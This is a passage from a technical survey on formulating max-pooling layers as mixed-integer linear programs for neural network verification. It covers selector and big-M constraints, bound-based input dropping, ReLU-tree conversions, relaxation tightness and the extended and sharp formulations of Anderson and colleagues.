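| x₁ | 0 to 4 | 3 | 4 |
| x₂ | 1 to 3 | 3 | 3 |
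| x₃ | −2 to 0.5 | dropped | dropped |
| x₄ | −1 to 2 | 5 | 5 |

The input x₂ is always at least 1, and x₃ is never above 0.5, so x₃ cannot be the maximum. Each of the other three inputs can be the maximum within their bounds. For example, x₄ is the maximum when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₄ = 2.

If two inputs are both always 1, each has an upper bound equal to the other's lower bound, so a rule that drops inputs on equality could drop both and leave none. Tjeng and colleagues state the criterion for dropping xᵢ as uᵢ ≤ l_max, where l_max is the largest lower bound in the window, including that of xᵢ. Taken literally, this would drop even an input that is always 1 when the only other input lies between 0 and 0.5. A safe procedure keeps one input whose lower bound equals l_max and drops every other input whose upper bound is at most l_max. The kept input is always at least as large as the dropped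 ones, so the maximum stays the same.

Comparing bounds overlooks some inputs that the verifier could drop. Suppose x₁ = z and x₂ = z − 0.1, with z between 0 and 1. Their ranges overlap, but x₂ is always smaller. Anderson and colleagues describe a test that detects this, for a maximum of affine functions f₁, …, fₖ over a bounded set of inputs defined by linear constraints. For each function fᵢ, it solves the linear program

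maximize Δ, subject to Δ ≤ fᵢ(z) − fⱼ(z) for every j other than i

over all allowed z. If the optimal Δ is 0 or less, fᵢ never exceeds all the other functions at once, and the verifier can remove it.

The test can also remove a function that no other single function always matches or exceeds. In max(z, −z, 0) with z between −1 and 1, the constant 0 is above z for negative z and above −z for positive z, but one of the two is always at least 0. The linear program gives Δ = 0, so the constant is unnecessary. The verifier has to retest the remaining functions after each removal, because two identical functions would both give Δ = 0 and it can remove only one of them. The test requires solving one linear program per input of the window. Deeper in the network, where the inputs are no longer affine functions of the image, the verifier can run the test over the LP relaxation of the earlier layers.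 The test then misses some removable inputs but never removes a necessary one.

### Computing the bounds in stages

For maxima, Tjeng and colleagues again run the cheaper bounding methods first, and they stop refining the bounds of an input once the verifier can drop it:

1. The verifier begins with every input in the active set, with infinite bounds, and with l_max set to minus infinity.
2. It takes the next bounding method and goes through the inputs one by one. If an input's best known upper bound is below l_max, it removes the input from the active set and computes nothing further for it.
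3. Otherwise it computes new upper and lower bounds with the current method, keeps them if they are better than the old ones, and raises l_max if the new lower bound is higher.
4. When it has used every method, it returns the active set and the bounds.

Suppose the verifier bounds the inputs in the example window first with interval arithmetic, which gives the bounds in the table, and then with linear programming. The first pass removes no inputs, because every upper bound is still infinite when the verifier checks it, but it raises l_max to 1. In the second pass, the verifier removes x₃ because its upper bound of 0.5 is below l_max. It then solves two linear programs for each of the other three inputs, so it solves six instead of eight.

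The procedure removes an input only if its upper bound is strictly below l_max, so equal bounds cannot empty the active set. This strict test also keeps some inputs that the verifier could safely drop. The procedure does not compare bounds again after the last method, so if linear programming lowered the upper bound of x₄ from 2 to 0.9, it would still return x₄ as active. One more comparison of the final bounds would remove x₄ with very little computation.

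### How loose the relaxation is

At x₁ = x₂ = 2 and x₄ = 0.5, the true output of the example window is 2. With x₃ dropped and the smaller constants, the relaxation requires

y ≤ 2 + 3·(1 − a₁),  y ≤ 2 + 3·(1 − a₂),  y ≤ 0.5 + 5·(1 − a₄)

where the selectors are fractions that sum to 1. Solving each inequality for 1 − aᵢ and adding the results gives

(y − 2)/3 + (y − 2)/3 + (y − 0.5)/5 ≤ 2

The right-hand side is 2 because the three selectors sum to 1, and 3 − 1 = 2. The largest y the relaxation allows is 51.5/13, or about 3.96, when a₁ and a₂ are about 0.35 and a₄ is about 0.31. The bounds alone give y ≤ 4, so the big-M constraints add almost nothing at this point. Any linear relaxation based on these bounds has some of this error, since even the convex hull allows y = 3.5 here.

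With the larger constant for x₁, the same calculation gives 4.17, which is worse than the simple bound of 4. Keeping x₃ in the program, with x₃ = 0 and a constant of 6, raises the limit from 3.96 to 4.29, because the solver can assign some of the total weight of 1 to a₃ and so loosen the other constraints. Dropping an input therefore tightens the relaxation and removes a binary variable. The verifier should also give y its own bounds, here 1 and 4, to exclude values such as 4.29.

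Larger windows make the relaxation looser. If all k inputs lie between 0 and 1, every constant is 1, and adding the constraints gives

y ≤ (average of the inputs) + (k − 1)/k

When every input is 0.2, the limit is 0.7 for two inputs and 0.95 for four. For the nine inputs of a 3×3 window, the limit would be 1.09, so only the bound y ≤ 1 has any effect.

The verifier Planet, as Bunel and colleagues describe it, bounds the maximum without selectors:

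y ≤ (x₁ − l₁) + … + (xₖ − lₖ) + l_max

This inequality is valid because the maximum equals some xₛ = (xₛ − lₛ) + lₛ, the other differences are never negative, and lₛ is at most l_max. At the point above, with x₃ dropped, it gives only y ≤ 5.5. But when every input is at its lower bound, it gives the exact value of 1, while the selector constraints allow 2.46. A program can also include this inequality, which adds one constraint per window.

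Branching reduces the error unevenly. If the solver sets a₁ = 1, then y = x₁ and the relaxation of the window is exact. If it sets a₁ = 0, x₁ can no longer supply the output, but the constant for x₄ still includes the upper bound of x₁. At the same point, the relaxation allows y = 3.31, although no remaining input can exceed 3. Recomputing the constants for x₂ and x₄ alone would lower this to 2.5. A general solver may not do this, because it receives only the finished constraints, not the rule that produced the constants.

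### Merging ReLU with max-pooling

Convolutional networks often apply a ReLU to every unit before max-pooling. The two operations together compute a single maximum:

max(max(x₁, 0), …, max(xₖ, 0)) = max(0, x₁, …, xₖ)

Max-pooling over the ReLU outputs gives the same value as taking the maximum of 0 and the raw inputs xᵢ, because both equal the smallest number that is at least 0 and at least as large as every xᵢ. The verifier can therefore leave out the ReLUs and encode that single maximum.

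Consider a convolutional layer with 32 filters that each produce a 24×24 grid. Pooling in separate 2×2 windows gives 32·12·12 = 4,608 windows. Before the verifier removes any stable ReLUs or unnecessary inputs, the two encodings have these sizes:

| Encoding | Binary variables per window | Binary variables in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs, then max-pooling | 4 + 4 | 36,864 |
| One maximum that includes 0 | 5 | 23,040 |

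Because the selectors of a window sum to 1, one of them can also be written as 1 minus the sum of the others. This removes one binary variable per window from both encodings, leaving 32,256 and 18,432 variables respectively.

In the merged encoding, the rules for dropping inputs replace the simplifications for stable ReLUs. An input with an upper bound of 0 or less drops out, just as an always-inactive ReLU would. The constant 0 drops out if any input has a lower bound of 0 or more. In the example window, x₂ is always at least 1, so the merged encoding has three selectors, for x₁, x₂ and x₄. The separate encoding needs the same three selectors plus a binary variable for the ReLU of x₄. It can drop the ReLU of x₃ because that unit's output never exceeds 0.5, which is below the lower bound of x₂.

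Merging also removes a common source of ties. If all four inputs are negative, all four ReLUs output 0, so any of the four selectors can equal 1. The separate encoding therefore has four solutions for the same window, while the merged encoding has one, which selects the constant 0 as the output.

However, fewer binary variables do not guarantee a tighter relaxation. In the example window at x₁ = x₂ = 2 and x₄ = 0.5, the separate encoding allows the ReLU of x₄ to output up to 1. But since that output is never negative, the constant for x₄ falls from 5 to 4, and the limit on y becomes 3.91 instead of 3.96. Removing the ReLU can therefore discard some information about the range of an input.

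The verifier can merge the layers only if no other part of the network uses the individual ReLU outputs. Batch normalization between the ReLUs and max-pooling can also prevent merging. If its scale is positive, the verifier can pool first and normalize afterwards, but a negative scale reverses the order of the values, so the largest normalized value comes from the smallest ReLU output. The verifier cannot merge leaky ReLUs into a maximum with 0, but because they are increasing functions, it can apply max-pooling first without changing the network's output. Besides its four selectors, a 2×2 window then needs one binary variable for a single leaky ReLU instead of four binary variables for four leaky ReLUs.

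Some recent formulations still keep the two layers separate. *Mathematical Programming Models for Exact and Interpretable Formulation of Neural Networks* (2025) encodes each ReLU with its own binary variable, then adds variables that mark which position in the window has the maximum. It computes one negative lower bound and one positive upper bound per layer and uses them in the ReLU constraints for every unit. With these bounds, no ReLU counts as stable, and no input's upper bound falls below another's lower bound. A verifier would need separate bounds for each unit to shrink the program in the ways described above.

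### False counterexamples and large constants

Large values of Mᵢ can cause the same rounding problems as large bounds on a ReLU. Bunel and colleagues encountered false counterexamples on a set of 500 collision-detection queries. The network is small, with six inputs, a layer of 40 units, a max-pooling layer, a layer of 19 units and two outputs. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) describes it in more detail. Several versions of the MILP verifier used the solver to search for any input that violated the property, and some of the inputs they returned did not violate it. Bunel and colleagues attribute these errors to the large constants in the big-M constraints.

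Only the versions that had the solver minimize the network's output answered every query correctly. In these queries, the property holds if the output is always positive. A solver that looks for any violation can stop at an output of exactly 0, where a tiny rounding error determines the answer, while one that minimizes the output continues until it finds a clearly negative value. The network contains both ReLUs and max-pooling, so the experiment does not show which constants caused the errors.

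### Other ways to state the choice

**Indicator constraints** let the modeller give the solver the logical condition "if aᵢ = 1, then y ≤ xᵢ" without choosing Mᵢ. Fischetti and Jo (2017) express max-pooling this way in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) does too, and notes that several solvers accept indicator constraints directly.

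Good bounds still matter with indicator constraints. Fischetti and Jo explain that the solver either converts each condition into a big-M constraint or handles it during the search. Solvers can derive the big-M constants by passing the input bounds forward through the network, but the results can be inaccurate. Without a constant, the relaxation loses the condition's upper limit on y. Fischetti and Jo warn that indicator constraints tend to produce very hard problems.

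In their 2017 experiments on digit classifiers, which contained ReLUs but no max-pooling, precomputed bounds let the solver CPLEX handle many more images. On the largest network, with 70 ReLUs, CPLEX found the optimal adversarial example and proved it optimal within 300 seconds for 7% of the images, and for 67% when the bounds had been tightened beforehand, layer by layer. On a network with 54 ReLUs, the share rose from 24% to 98%. The 300 seconds exclude the time spent computing the bounds, which they limited to five minutes per bound.

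A special ordered set of type 1 is a list of variables of which at most one may be nonzero, and many solvers can branch on such a list directly. To encode a maximum, the modeller lets each aᵢ be any non-negative number, keeps the requirement that they sum to 1, and puts each aᵢ in its own set with the difference y − xᵢ. At least one aᵢ must be positive, and the corresponding difference must then be 0, so y equals that input. This encoding needs no binary variables or big-M constants. But unless the solver adds big-M constraints itself, the only upper limit on y in the relaxation is again y's own bound.

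**Fewer binary variables.** A choice among k inputs needs only log₂ k binary variables, rounded up, if each input has its own binary code. For four inputs with the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11, the selectors become continuous variables between 0 and 1, and two binary variables b₁ and b₂ control them:

a₃ + a₄ = b₁,  a₂ + a₄ = b₂,  a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ = 1

For example, if b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, then a₂ + a₄ = 0 and a₃ + a₄ = 1, so a₃ = 1. For the 4,608 merged windows above, each with five possible inputs, this reduces the number of binary variables from 23,040 to 13,824.

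The relaxation in x and y is as loose as before, because any fractional selectors that sum to 1 correspond to some fractional b₁ and b₂. But branching on b₁ lets a solver divide the possibilities more evenly. Fixing b₁ always rules out two of the four inputs, whereas setting an ordinary selector to 0 rules out one and setting it to 1 rules out three. However, the solver can no longer select an input by fixing a single binary variable.

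**Built-in maximum constraints.** Some solvers and modelling packages let the user write the maximum directly. Gurobi accepts constraints of the form y = max(x₁, …, xₖ, c), where c is an optional constant, so setting c = 0 merges the ReLUs with max-pooling. docplex, IBM's modelling package for CPLEX, also has a maximum function. These features save work and prevent mistakes in the constraints, but the software still has to translate the maximum into a form that branch and bound can handle. The user should therefore pass the computed bounds to the solver, and can also drop unnecessary inputs beforehand.

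Once the inequalities are written out, they can be used with any MILP solver. Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier on the same digit classifier with Gurobi and two open-source solvers, Cbc and GLPK. The average time per image was 3.5 seconds with Gurobi, 18.9 seconds with Cbc and 35.8 seconds with GLPK, which reached the time limit on almost 4% of the images. However, none of the networks they describe contains a max-pooling layer, and their formulation needs a maximum only at the output, to find the highest-scoring rival class. These timings therefore do not show how well the selector encoding handles thousands of pooling windows.

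## Max-pooling rewritten as ReLU units

A verifier can also handle max-pooling without a new kind of constraint. Computing the maximum of two numbers takes only one ReLU, so a preprocessing step can replace every pooling window with a small, equivalent ReLU network. Bunel and colleagues describe this conversion for Reluplex, an early verifier that did not support max-pooling.

The main argument for rewriting max-pooling as ReLU units is that methods for the ReLU are far more developed. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) notes that researchers had studied the ReLU intensively but had not agreed on a standard relaxation of the maximum. After the conversion, the verifier can apply its existing code for bounds, relaxations and branching to the pooling layers, along with the extra inequalities that Anderson and colleagues derived for the ReLU.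 Having fewer kinds of constraint also leaves fewer places for a programming error that makes the verifier unsound. Šíma and Cabessa had a similar motive in *The Power of Max Pooling Layer* (2025). They wanted to apply AppMax, a method based on linear programming that estimates the error of networks run at reduced numerical precision, to networks with max-pooling.

### The maximum of two numbers

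The conversion rests on the identity

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The maximum of two inputs x₁ and x₂ equals ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. If x₁ is larger, the ReLU outputs x₁ − x₂, and adding x₂ gives x₁. Otherwise the ReLU outputs 0, which leaves x₂. The program encodes the ReLU with the usual four inequalities and needs a binary variable only if x₁ − x₂ can change sign.

When x₁ and x₂ come straight from a linear layer, the verifier can fold the subtraction into that layer, which helps when x₁ and x₂ depend on each other. In the earlier example with x₁ = z and x₂ = z − 0.1, the folded difference is always 0.1, so interval arithmetic alone is enough to show that the ReLU is stable.

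The identity adds x₂ to the output of the ReLU, which amounts to a skip connection. A MILP can express this with an equation, but some verifiers accept only strictly layered networks, in which each layer reads nothing except the layer before it. In such a network x₂ must itself pass through the ReLU layer, which would turn negative values into 0. Bunel and colleagues therefore use the form

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − l₂) + l₂

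where l₂ is a lower bound on x₂. Since x₂ − l₂ is never negative, the second ReLU is always active and needs no binary variable. For example, if l₂ = −1 and x₂ = −0.5, the second ReLU outputs 0.5, and adding l₂ restores −0.5.

In the formula max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − l₂) + l₂, l₂ must be a valid lower bound on x₂, because it is now part of the network. With l₂ = 0, x₁ = −3 and x₂ = −1, the formula gives 0 instead of −1. Writing x₂ as ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) avoids the bound, but both of these units are unstable if x₂ can change sign.

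### Trees and chains of comparisons

For a larger window, the converter takes maxima of maxima:

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = max(max(x₁, x₂), max(x₃, x₄))

Each comparison uses one ReLU and eliminates one input, so a window with k inputs needs k − 1 comparisons in any order and has at most k − 1 unstable ReLUs. A balanced tree has ⌈log₂ k⌉ levels, while a chain, which compares each new input with the largest value so far, has k − 1. The verifier in *CAPM* (2024) uses a chain that starts from 0, which doesn't change the maximum because its pooling layers receive nonnegative ReLU outputs.

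The selector encoding also leaves k − 1 free choices, because its k selectors sum to 1. However, the two encodings allow different numbers of combinations:

| Window | Comparisons | Levels in a tree | Levels in a chain | Combinations of comparison results | Combinations of selectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 3×3 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 256 | 9 |

The extra combinations come from comparisons that do not affect the output. For example, if x₁ is the largest of four inputs, the program still has a binary variable for the result of comparing x₃ with x₄.

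The order of pairing can also change the number of unstable units. In the shared example window, x₃ is never the maximum. If the converter pairs x₃ with x₂, the difference x₃ − x₂ lies between −5 and −0.5, so the ReLU is stable. If it pairs x₃ with x₄, the difference lies between −4 and 1.5, and the program gains an unnecessary binary variable. The verifier should therefore drop inputs that can never be the maximum before it builds the tree.

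### How the order of pairing changes the relaxation

With x₃ dropped, the example window has three inputs: x₁ between 0 and 4, x₂ between 1 and 3, and x₄ between −1 and 2. At x₁ = x₂ = 2 and x₄ = 0.5, the true output is 2, but the selector encoding allows 3.96.

Suppose the converter pairs x₂ with x₄ first and calls their maximum z. The difference x₂ − x₄ lies between −1 and 4 and equals 1.5 at this point. The upper line of the ReLU triangle then allows the ReLU to output 4·(1.5 + 1)/5 = 2, so z can reach 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. The second comparison is between x₁ and z. Since z lies between 1 and 3, the difference x₁ − z lies between −3 and 3, and the relaxation allows

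y ≤ z + 3·(x₁ − z + 3)/6 = (x₁ + z + 3)/2 = 3.75

The other two orders are looser at the same point:

| First pair | Largest value of the pair's maximum in the relaxation | Bounds on the pair's maximum | Largest y in the relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ and x₄ | 2.5 | 1 to 3 | 3.75 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 3.5 | 1 to 4 | 3.83 |
| x₁ and x₄ | 3 | 0 to 4 | 4 |

Two of the orders are tighter than the selector encoding here, and one is looser. The convex hull allows values up to 3.5. No order is tightest at every point. At x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 and x₄ = −1, pairing x₂ with x₄ first allows values up to 3.7, but pairing x₁ with x₂ first lowers that limit to 3.58.

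These figures assume good bounds on the intermediate maximum. The maximum of two numbers is at least the larger of their lower bounds and at most the larger of their upper bounds, so z = max(x₁, x₂) lies between 1 and 4. A verifier that treats the formula as ordinary network layers and applies interval arithmetic adds the range of x₂, from 1 to 3, to the range of the ReLU, from 0 to 3, and gets a wider range for z, from 1 to 6. The limit on y then rises from 3.83 to 4.

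Writing the same maximum as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) makes the bounds from interval arithmetic even looser. The range of z becomes 0 to 7, and the upper bound on y becomes 4.5, although the bounds on the inputs already imply y ≤ 4. Linear programming only partly corrects this. Maximizing z over the relaxation of the first comparison gives 5, at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, and the upper bound on y is then 3.93. The converter should therefore pass the verifier the bounds from the rule for maxima, instead of having it compute them from the ReLUs.

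### Branching on a comparison

Fixing the binary variable of a comparison adds one linear inequality, either x₁ ≥ x₂ or x₁ ≤ x₂, which the verifier can use to tighten other bounds. Setting a selector to 1 makes its input the maximum of the whole window, but setting it to 0 only requires some other input to supply the output, which no single linear inequality on the inputs can express.

The last comparison in a tree determines which half of the window contains the maximum. For a 2×2 window, that leaves two candidates in each branch, and one more comparison identifies the maximum. The solver can also branch on the comparisons in an unhelpful order. In the example window, with x₂ and x₄ paired first, branching on the last comparison gives y = 2 where x₁ is larger and y ≤ 2.5 where z is larger. Branching first on x₂ against x₄ only gives y ≤ 3.5.

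The branch with a limit of 2.5 corresponds to setting the selector of x₁ to 0. In the selector encoding, that step left a limit of 3.31 unless the verifier recomputed the other constants. In the tree, the constants for comparing x₂ with x₄ need no correction because that comparison does not involve x₁.

Planet, the verifier from *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017), avoids both kinds of binary choice. Bunel and colleagues explain that it can split a pooling unit directly into one case per input, according to which input is the largest.

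### How many layers and units the conversion needs

Šíma and Cabessa prove that n ReLU units can compute the maximum of n non-negative numbers in ⌈log₂ n⌉ layers plus an output layer. Their construction, the balanced tree with skip connections, has n − 1 comparisons and one output ReLU, which is always active or exactly at 0 because the maximum is never negative. Networks that apply a ReLU before pooling meet the restriction to non-negative inputs. An older construction without skip connections also works for negative inputs but takes 3(n − 1) units. For a 3×3 window, the older construction uses 24 units and the newer one uses 9, and a MILP can use the smaller one directly.

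They also prove that no network of depth 2, meaning one hidden layer and an output unit, can compute the maximum of more than two non-negative numbers. The function max(x₁, x₂, x₃) has a crease where x₁ = x₂, but only where x₃ is smaller than both. A hidden unit that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a crease along the entire plane x₁ = x₂, including the part where x₃ is largest. Other units in the same layer can cancel the crease only along the whole plane. So for any window with three or more inputs, the conversion adds at least two hidden layers.

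For larger windows, some networks need fewer layers than the balanced tree. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, disproved the conjecture that the tree has the fewest possible layers by computing the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where the tree needs three. Rueß and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, then proved that two hidden layers are necessary and sufficient for three to twelve inputs. This range includes the 3×3 window, for which the tree needs four. Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently showed that two hidden layers are enough for up to eight inputs. They note that it remains open whether any fixed number of layers is enough for all window sizes.

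These shallow networks need many more units than the tree. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) gives one for six inputs with layers of 17 and 41 units, whereas the tree makes five comparisons. Smaller versions may exist, but *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) proves that with two hidden layers the width must grow at least as fast as about n²/8, where n is the number of inputs. Using fewer layers but more units is probably worse for a MILP, since unstable units add binary variables and layers do not. The relaxation is also likely to be loose, because it bounds each ReLU separately, while Myrisiotis's network gives the right output only when dozens of positive and negative terms cancel exactly.

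Šíma and Cabessa offer another way to limit depth, for inputs of limited precision. Their construction needs 21 units at depth 4 for four inputs, with weights as large as 256 for 16-bit integers. It requires a minimum gap between the largest value and the next one below it. A MILP treats the inputs as real numbers, which can be arbitrarily close without being equal, so the converted network could give a wrong maximum, whereas the tree is exact for all real inputs.

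### Accumulated error and lost structure

Ehlers objected to the conversion because it replaces each pooling unit with a much larger number of ReLUs. This objection is weaker for a MILP, because the comparisons need no more binary variables than the selectors do. The extra depth is a more serious problem, because each comparison takes the relaxed result of the previous one as input.

Consider four inputs that each lie between 0 and 1, at the point where all of them are 0 and the true output is therefore 0. For two values a and b in this range, the relaxation allows a maximum of up to (a + b + 1)/2. The balanced tree therefore allows 0.5 after the first level and (0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/2 = 1 after the second, which is no tighter than the bound y ≤ 1. A chain allows 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The selector encoding, which has no intermediate values, allows 0.75. In this example, the tree has fewer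 levels than the chain but a looser relaxation.

The conversion also hides which ReLUs belong to the same window. A general ReLU verifier can't easily detect that three of its units together compute one maximum, so it does not use the bound rule for a maximum or drop inputs that can never be the largest. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* instead keeps the maximum as a single constraint and derives bounds specific to it.

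Supporters of the conversion can reply that a loose relaxation affects only the running time, since branching on the comparisons still gives the exact maximum. The converter can also keep a list of the windows and add constraints for each, such as Planet's inequality for the maximum. When all four inputs are 0, this inequality gives y ≤ 0, which removes the error from the tree, the chain and the selector encoding. But adding these constraints requires special code for max-pooling, which the conversion was meant to make unnecessary.

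## Tighter formulations of the maximum

At x₁ = x₂ = 2 and x₄ = 0.5 in the example window, the true output is 2. The convex hull allows at most 3.5, but the relaxed selector encoding allows 3.96. Fixing a binary variable narrows this gap only in its own branch, whereas an inequality that tightens the window's relaxation helps in every branch. Since the number of branches can grow exponentially, even a tightening that requires a lot of computation may reduce the total solve time, as it did for Anderson and colleagues on ReLU networks.

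Anderson and colleagues study the general problem

y = max(f₁(z), …, fₖ(z)), with fᵢ(z) = wᵢ·z + bᵢ

where z ranges over a bounded polyhedron D, a bounded set defined by linear constraints. The functions fᵢ are the pieces of the maximum. For a pooling window, z can be the list of the window's own inputs or the values of the previous layer. A ReLU has two pieces, one of which is the constant 0.

### One copy of the inputs per piece

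The extended formulation gives each piece its own copy of z. Let Dᵢ be the part of D where fᵢ is the largest piece. The constraints are

z = c₁ + … + cₖ

y = (w₁·c₁ + b₁a₁) + … + (wₖ·cₖ + bₖaₖ)

cᵢ ∈ aᵢ·Dᵢ,  a₁ + … + aₖ = 1,  aᵢ ∈ {0, 1}

Here aᵢ·Dᵢ is the set Dᵢ with every point multiplied by aᵢ. If aᵢ = 0, the copy cᵢ must be 0. Exactly one selector equals 1, so only its copy can be nonzero. That copy equals z, and y is the value of the largest piece.

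This formulation is ideal. If a selector aᵢ is positive in the relaxation, dividing its copy cᵢ by aᵢ gives a point of Dᵢ. Every solution of the relaxation is therefore an average of actual input-output pairs, weighted by the selectors. A corner point cannot be an average of other solutions, so one selector equals 1 there and the rest equal 0.

In the example window, with a₁ = a₂ = 1/2, the copies can be (2, 0.5, 1) and (0, 1.5, −0.5) in the order x₁, x₂, x₄. Dividing by 1/2 gives two corners of the box of allowed inputs:

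| Weight | x₁ | x₂ | x₄ | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The window can produce both rows, so any convex relaxation must include their average. No linear relaxation based on these bounds can therefore give an upper limit below 3.5 at this point.

However, with k pieces and n variables in z, the formulation needs k·n extra variables, or (k − 1)·n after the modeller eliminates one copy by substitution. With that substitution, a 2×2 window over its own inputs needs 12 extra variables, and the earlier layer of 4,608 windows needs 55,296. Units with many inputs need more. The larger test network of Anderson and colleagues has a layer of 100 ReLUs that each read 800 values, so the layer needs 80,000 copied variables in addition to its 100 outputs.

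Size does not fully explain the disappointing speed, and Anderson and colleagues also suspect degeneracy, where more constraints meet at a corner than are needed to define it. When aᵢ = 0, every entry of the copy cᵢ is 0, and its scaled lower and upper bounds all hold with equality. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, can then take many steps without improving the solution. Similar problems occur outside neural networks. In *Small and Strong Formulations for Unions of Convex Sets*, Vielma (2017) notes that formulations with extra continuous variables often perform worse than expected, and that researchers often blame those variables.

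A modeller can also copy sums of inputs instead of single inputs. For the ReLU, Huchette and colleagues split the weighted inputs into groups and give each group's total its own copy. One group gives the big-M relaxation, and one group per input gives the extended formulation. The tightness of the relaxation depends on which inputs are grouped together as well as on the number of groups. For example, a ReLU of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ with every input between −1 and 1 has a true output of 0 at the point (1, −1, 1, −1), but big-M allows outputs up to 2. Grouping x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄ gives totals of 2 and −2, both at the ends of their ranges, so the relaxation allows only 0. Grouping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ gives two totals of 0, and the relaxation still allows outputs up to 2. Huchette and colleagues report that intermediate numbers of groups can outperform both extremes.

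### Removing the copies

The copies affect the rest of the program only through the values of y that they permit. For any z and selectors, there is a largest and a smallest such value. These limits, written as functions of z and the selectors, can replace the copies without loosening the formulation. However, they depend on the sets Dᵢ, which can have complicated shapes even when D is a box.

Anderson and colleagues therefore let each copy range over all of D. Their upper envelope is

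h(z, a) = the largest value of (w₁·c₁ + b₁a₁) + … + (wₖ·cₖ + bₖaₖ), subject to c₁ + … + cₖ = z and cᵢ ∈ aᵢ·D

and the formulation becomes

fᵢ(z) ≤ y for every i,  y ≤ h(z, a),  a₁ + … + aₖ = 1,  aᵢ ∈ {0, 1}

The formulation is still exact. If aₛ = 1, all other copies are 0 and h(z, a) = fₛ(z), so y equals fₛ(z) and is at least as large as every other piece.

The formulation is also sharp. For a fixed z, suppose the selectors maximize h. If one copy, divided by its selector, were a point where another piece is larger, moving that copy and its weight to the larger piece would increase h, which is a contradiction. Each copy, divided by its selector, therefore lies where its own piece is largest, so h is a weighted average of true outputs and belongs to the convex hull.

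The envelope h is itself the answer to a linear program, and a solver needs explicit inequalities. Linear programming duality supplies one for every vector α:

y ≤ α·z + Σᵢ (mᵢ(α) + bᵢ)·aᵢ, where mᵢ(α) is the largest value of (wᵢ − α)·z′ over all z′ in D

Each inequality holds because, if aₛ = 1, then y = wₛ·z + bₛ = α·z + (wₛ − α)·z + bₛ, and the middle term is at most mₛ(α). There are infinitely many vectors α, but finitely many of these inequalities imply all the others. When D is a box, each entry of α only needs to take the values of the k pieces' weights in that position.

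### Two pieces and three pieces

For two pieces the sharp formulation is also ideal, because the lower limits on y force each copy into the right region. Let z¹ and z² be the copies divided by their selectors, chosen to maximize h. Since f₂ is affine, f₂(z) = a₁f₂(z¹) + a₂f₂(z²). The constraints require

a₁f₁(z¹) + a₂f₂(z²) ≥ y ≥ f₂(z) = a₁f₂(z¹) + a₂f₂(z²)

If a₁ > 0, cancelling the common term gives f₁(z¹) ≥ f₂(z¹), so z¹ lies where f₁ is the largest. The same argument works for z². This covers the largest value of y.

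For given z and selectors, the smallest output that an average of real points can have is the true maximum at z. If f₂ is the larger piece at z, we can move z¹ and z² towards z, keeping their average fixed, until z¹ reaches the boundary where f₁ = f₂. The average output is then a₁f₂(z¹) + a₂f₂(z²) = f₂(z).

With three pieces, the comparison with f₂ gives only a bound on the sum of two terms, a₁(f₁(z¹) − f₂(z¹)) + a₃(f₃(z³) − f₂(z³)) ≥ 0, so one term can be negative if the other offsets it.

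An example adapted from Anderson and colleagues has the pieces 1 − z, 0 and z − 2, with z between 0 and 3. Each is the largest on an interval of length 1. With z = 1.5 and selectors (0, 1/2, 1/2), the envelope h allows the second piece to be evaluated at 0 and the third at 3, which gives y = 0.5. But the second piece is not the largest at 0, where the first piece equals 1. If each piece must be evaluated where it is the largest, the only possible points are 1 for the second piece and 2 for the third, which give y = 0. The lower limit on y can be too weak, as the upper limit is here. With z = 1 and selectors (1/2, 0, 1/2), the only valid points are 0 for the first piece and 2 for the third, which give y = 0.5, but the sharp formulation also allows y = 0.

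Anderson and colleagues call the formulation hereditarily sharp because, when the solver sets aᵢ = 0, the copy cᵢ disappears from h and leaves the envelope for the maximum of the other pieces. The example also shows that this envelope can be looser than an ideal formulation's. With a₁ = 0, it is the envelope for max(0, z − 2) over the whole interval from 0 to 3, which allows y = 0.5 at z = 1.5. The points where one of these two pieces is the largest overall all have z ≥ 1, and their hull allows only 0.25, the bound an ideal formulation would give in this branch.

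### A pooling window over its own inputs

For a pooling window over its own inputs, z is the list x₁, …, xₖ, the domain is the box lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ, and the i-th piece is simply xᵢ. The envelope h then adds up the i-th entry of the i-th copy over all i. Call this entry pᵢ. It obeys two limits:

- The copy lies in aᵢ·D, so pᵢ ≤ uᵢaᵢ.
- The other copies contain the rest of xᵢ. Their selectors sum to 1 − aᵢ, so the rest is at least lᵢ(1 − aᵢ), and pᵢ ≤ xᵢ − lᵢ(1 − aᵢ).

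The smaller of the two limits is always attainable, and the entries for different inputs do not interfere with each other. Therefore

y ≤ Σᵢ min(uᵢaᵢ, xᵢ − lᵢ(1 − aᵢ))

A number is at most a sum of k minima, each of two terms, exactly when it is at most every sum formed by choosing one term from each minimum. This gives 2ᵏ linear inequalities, or 16 for a 2×2 window and 512 for a 3×3 window.

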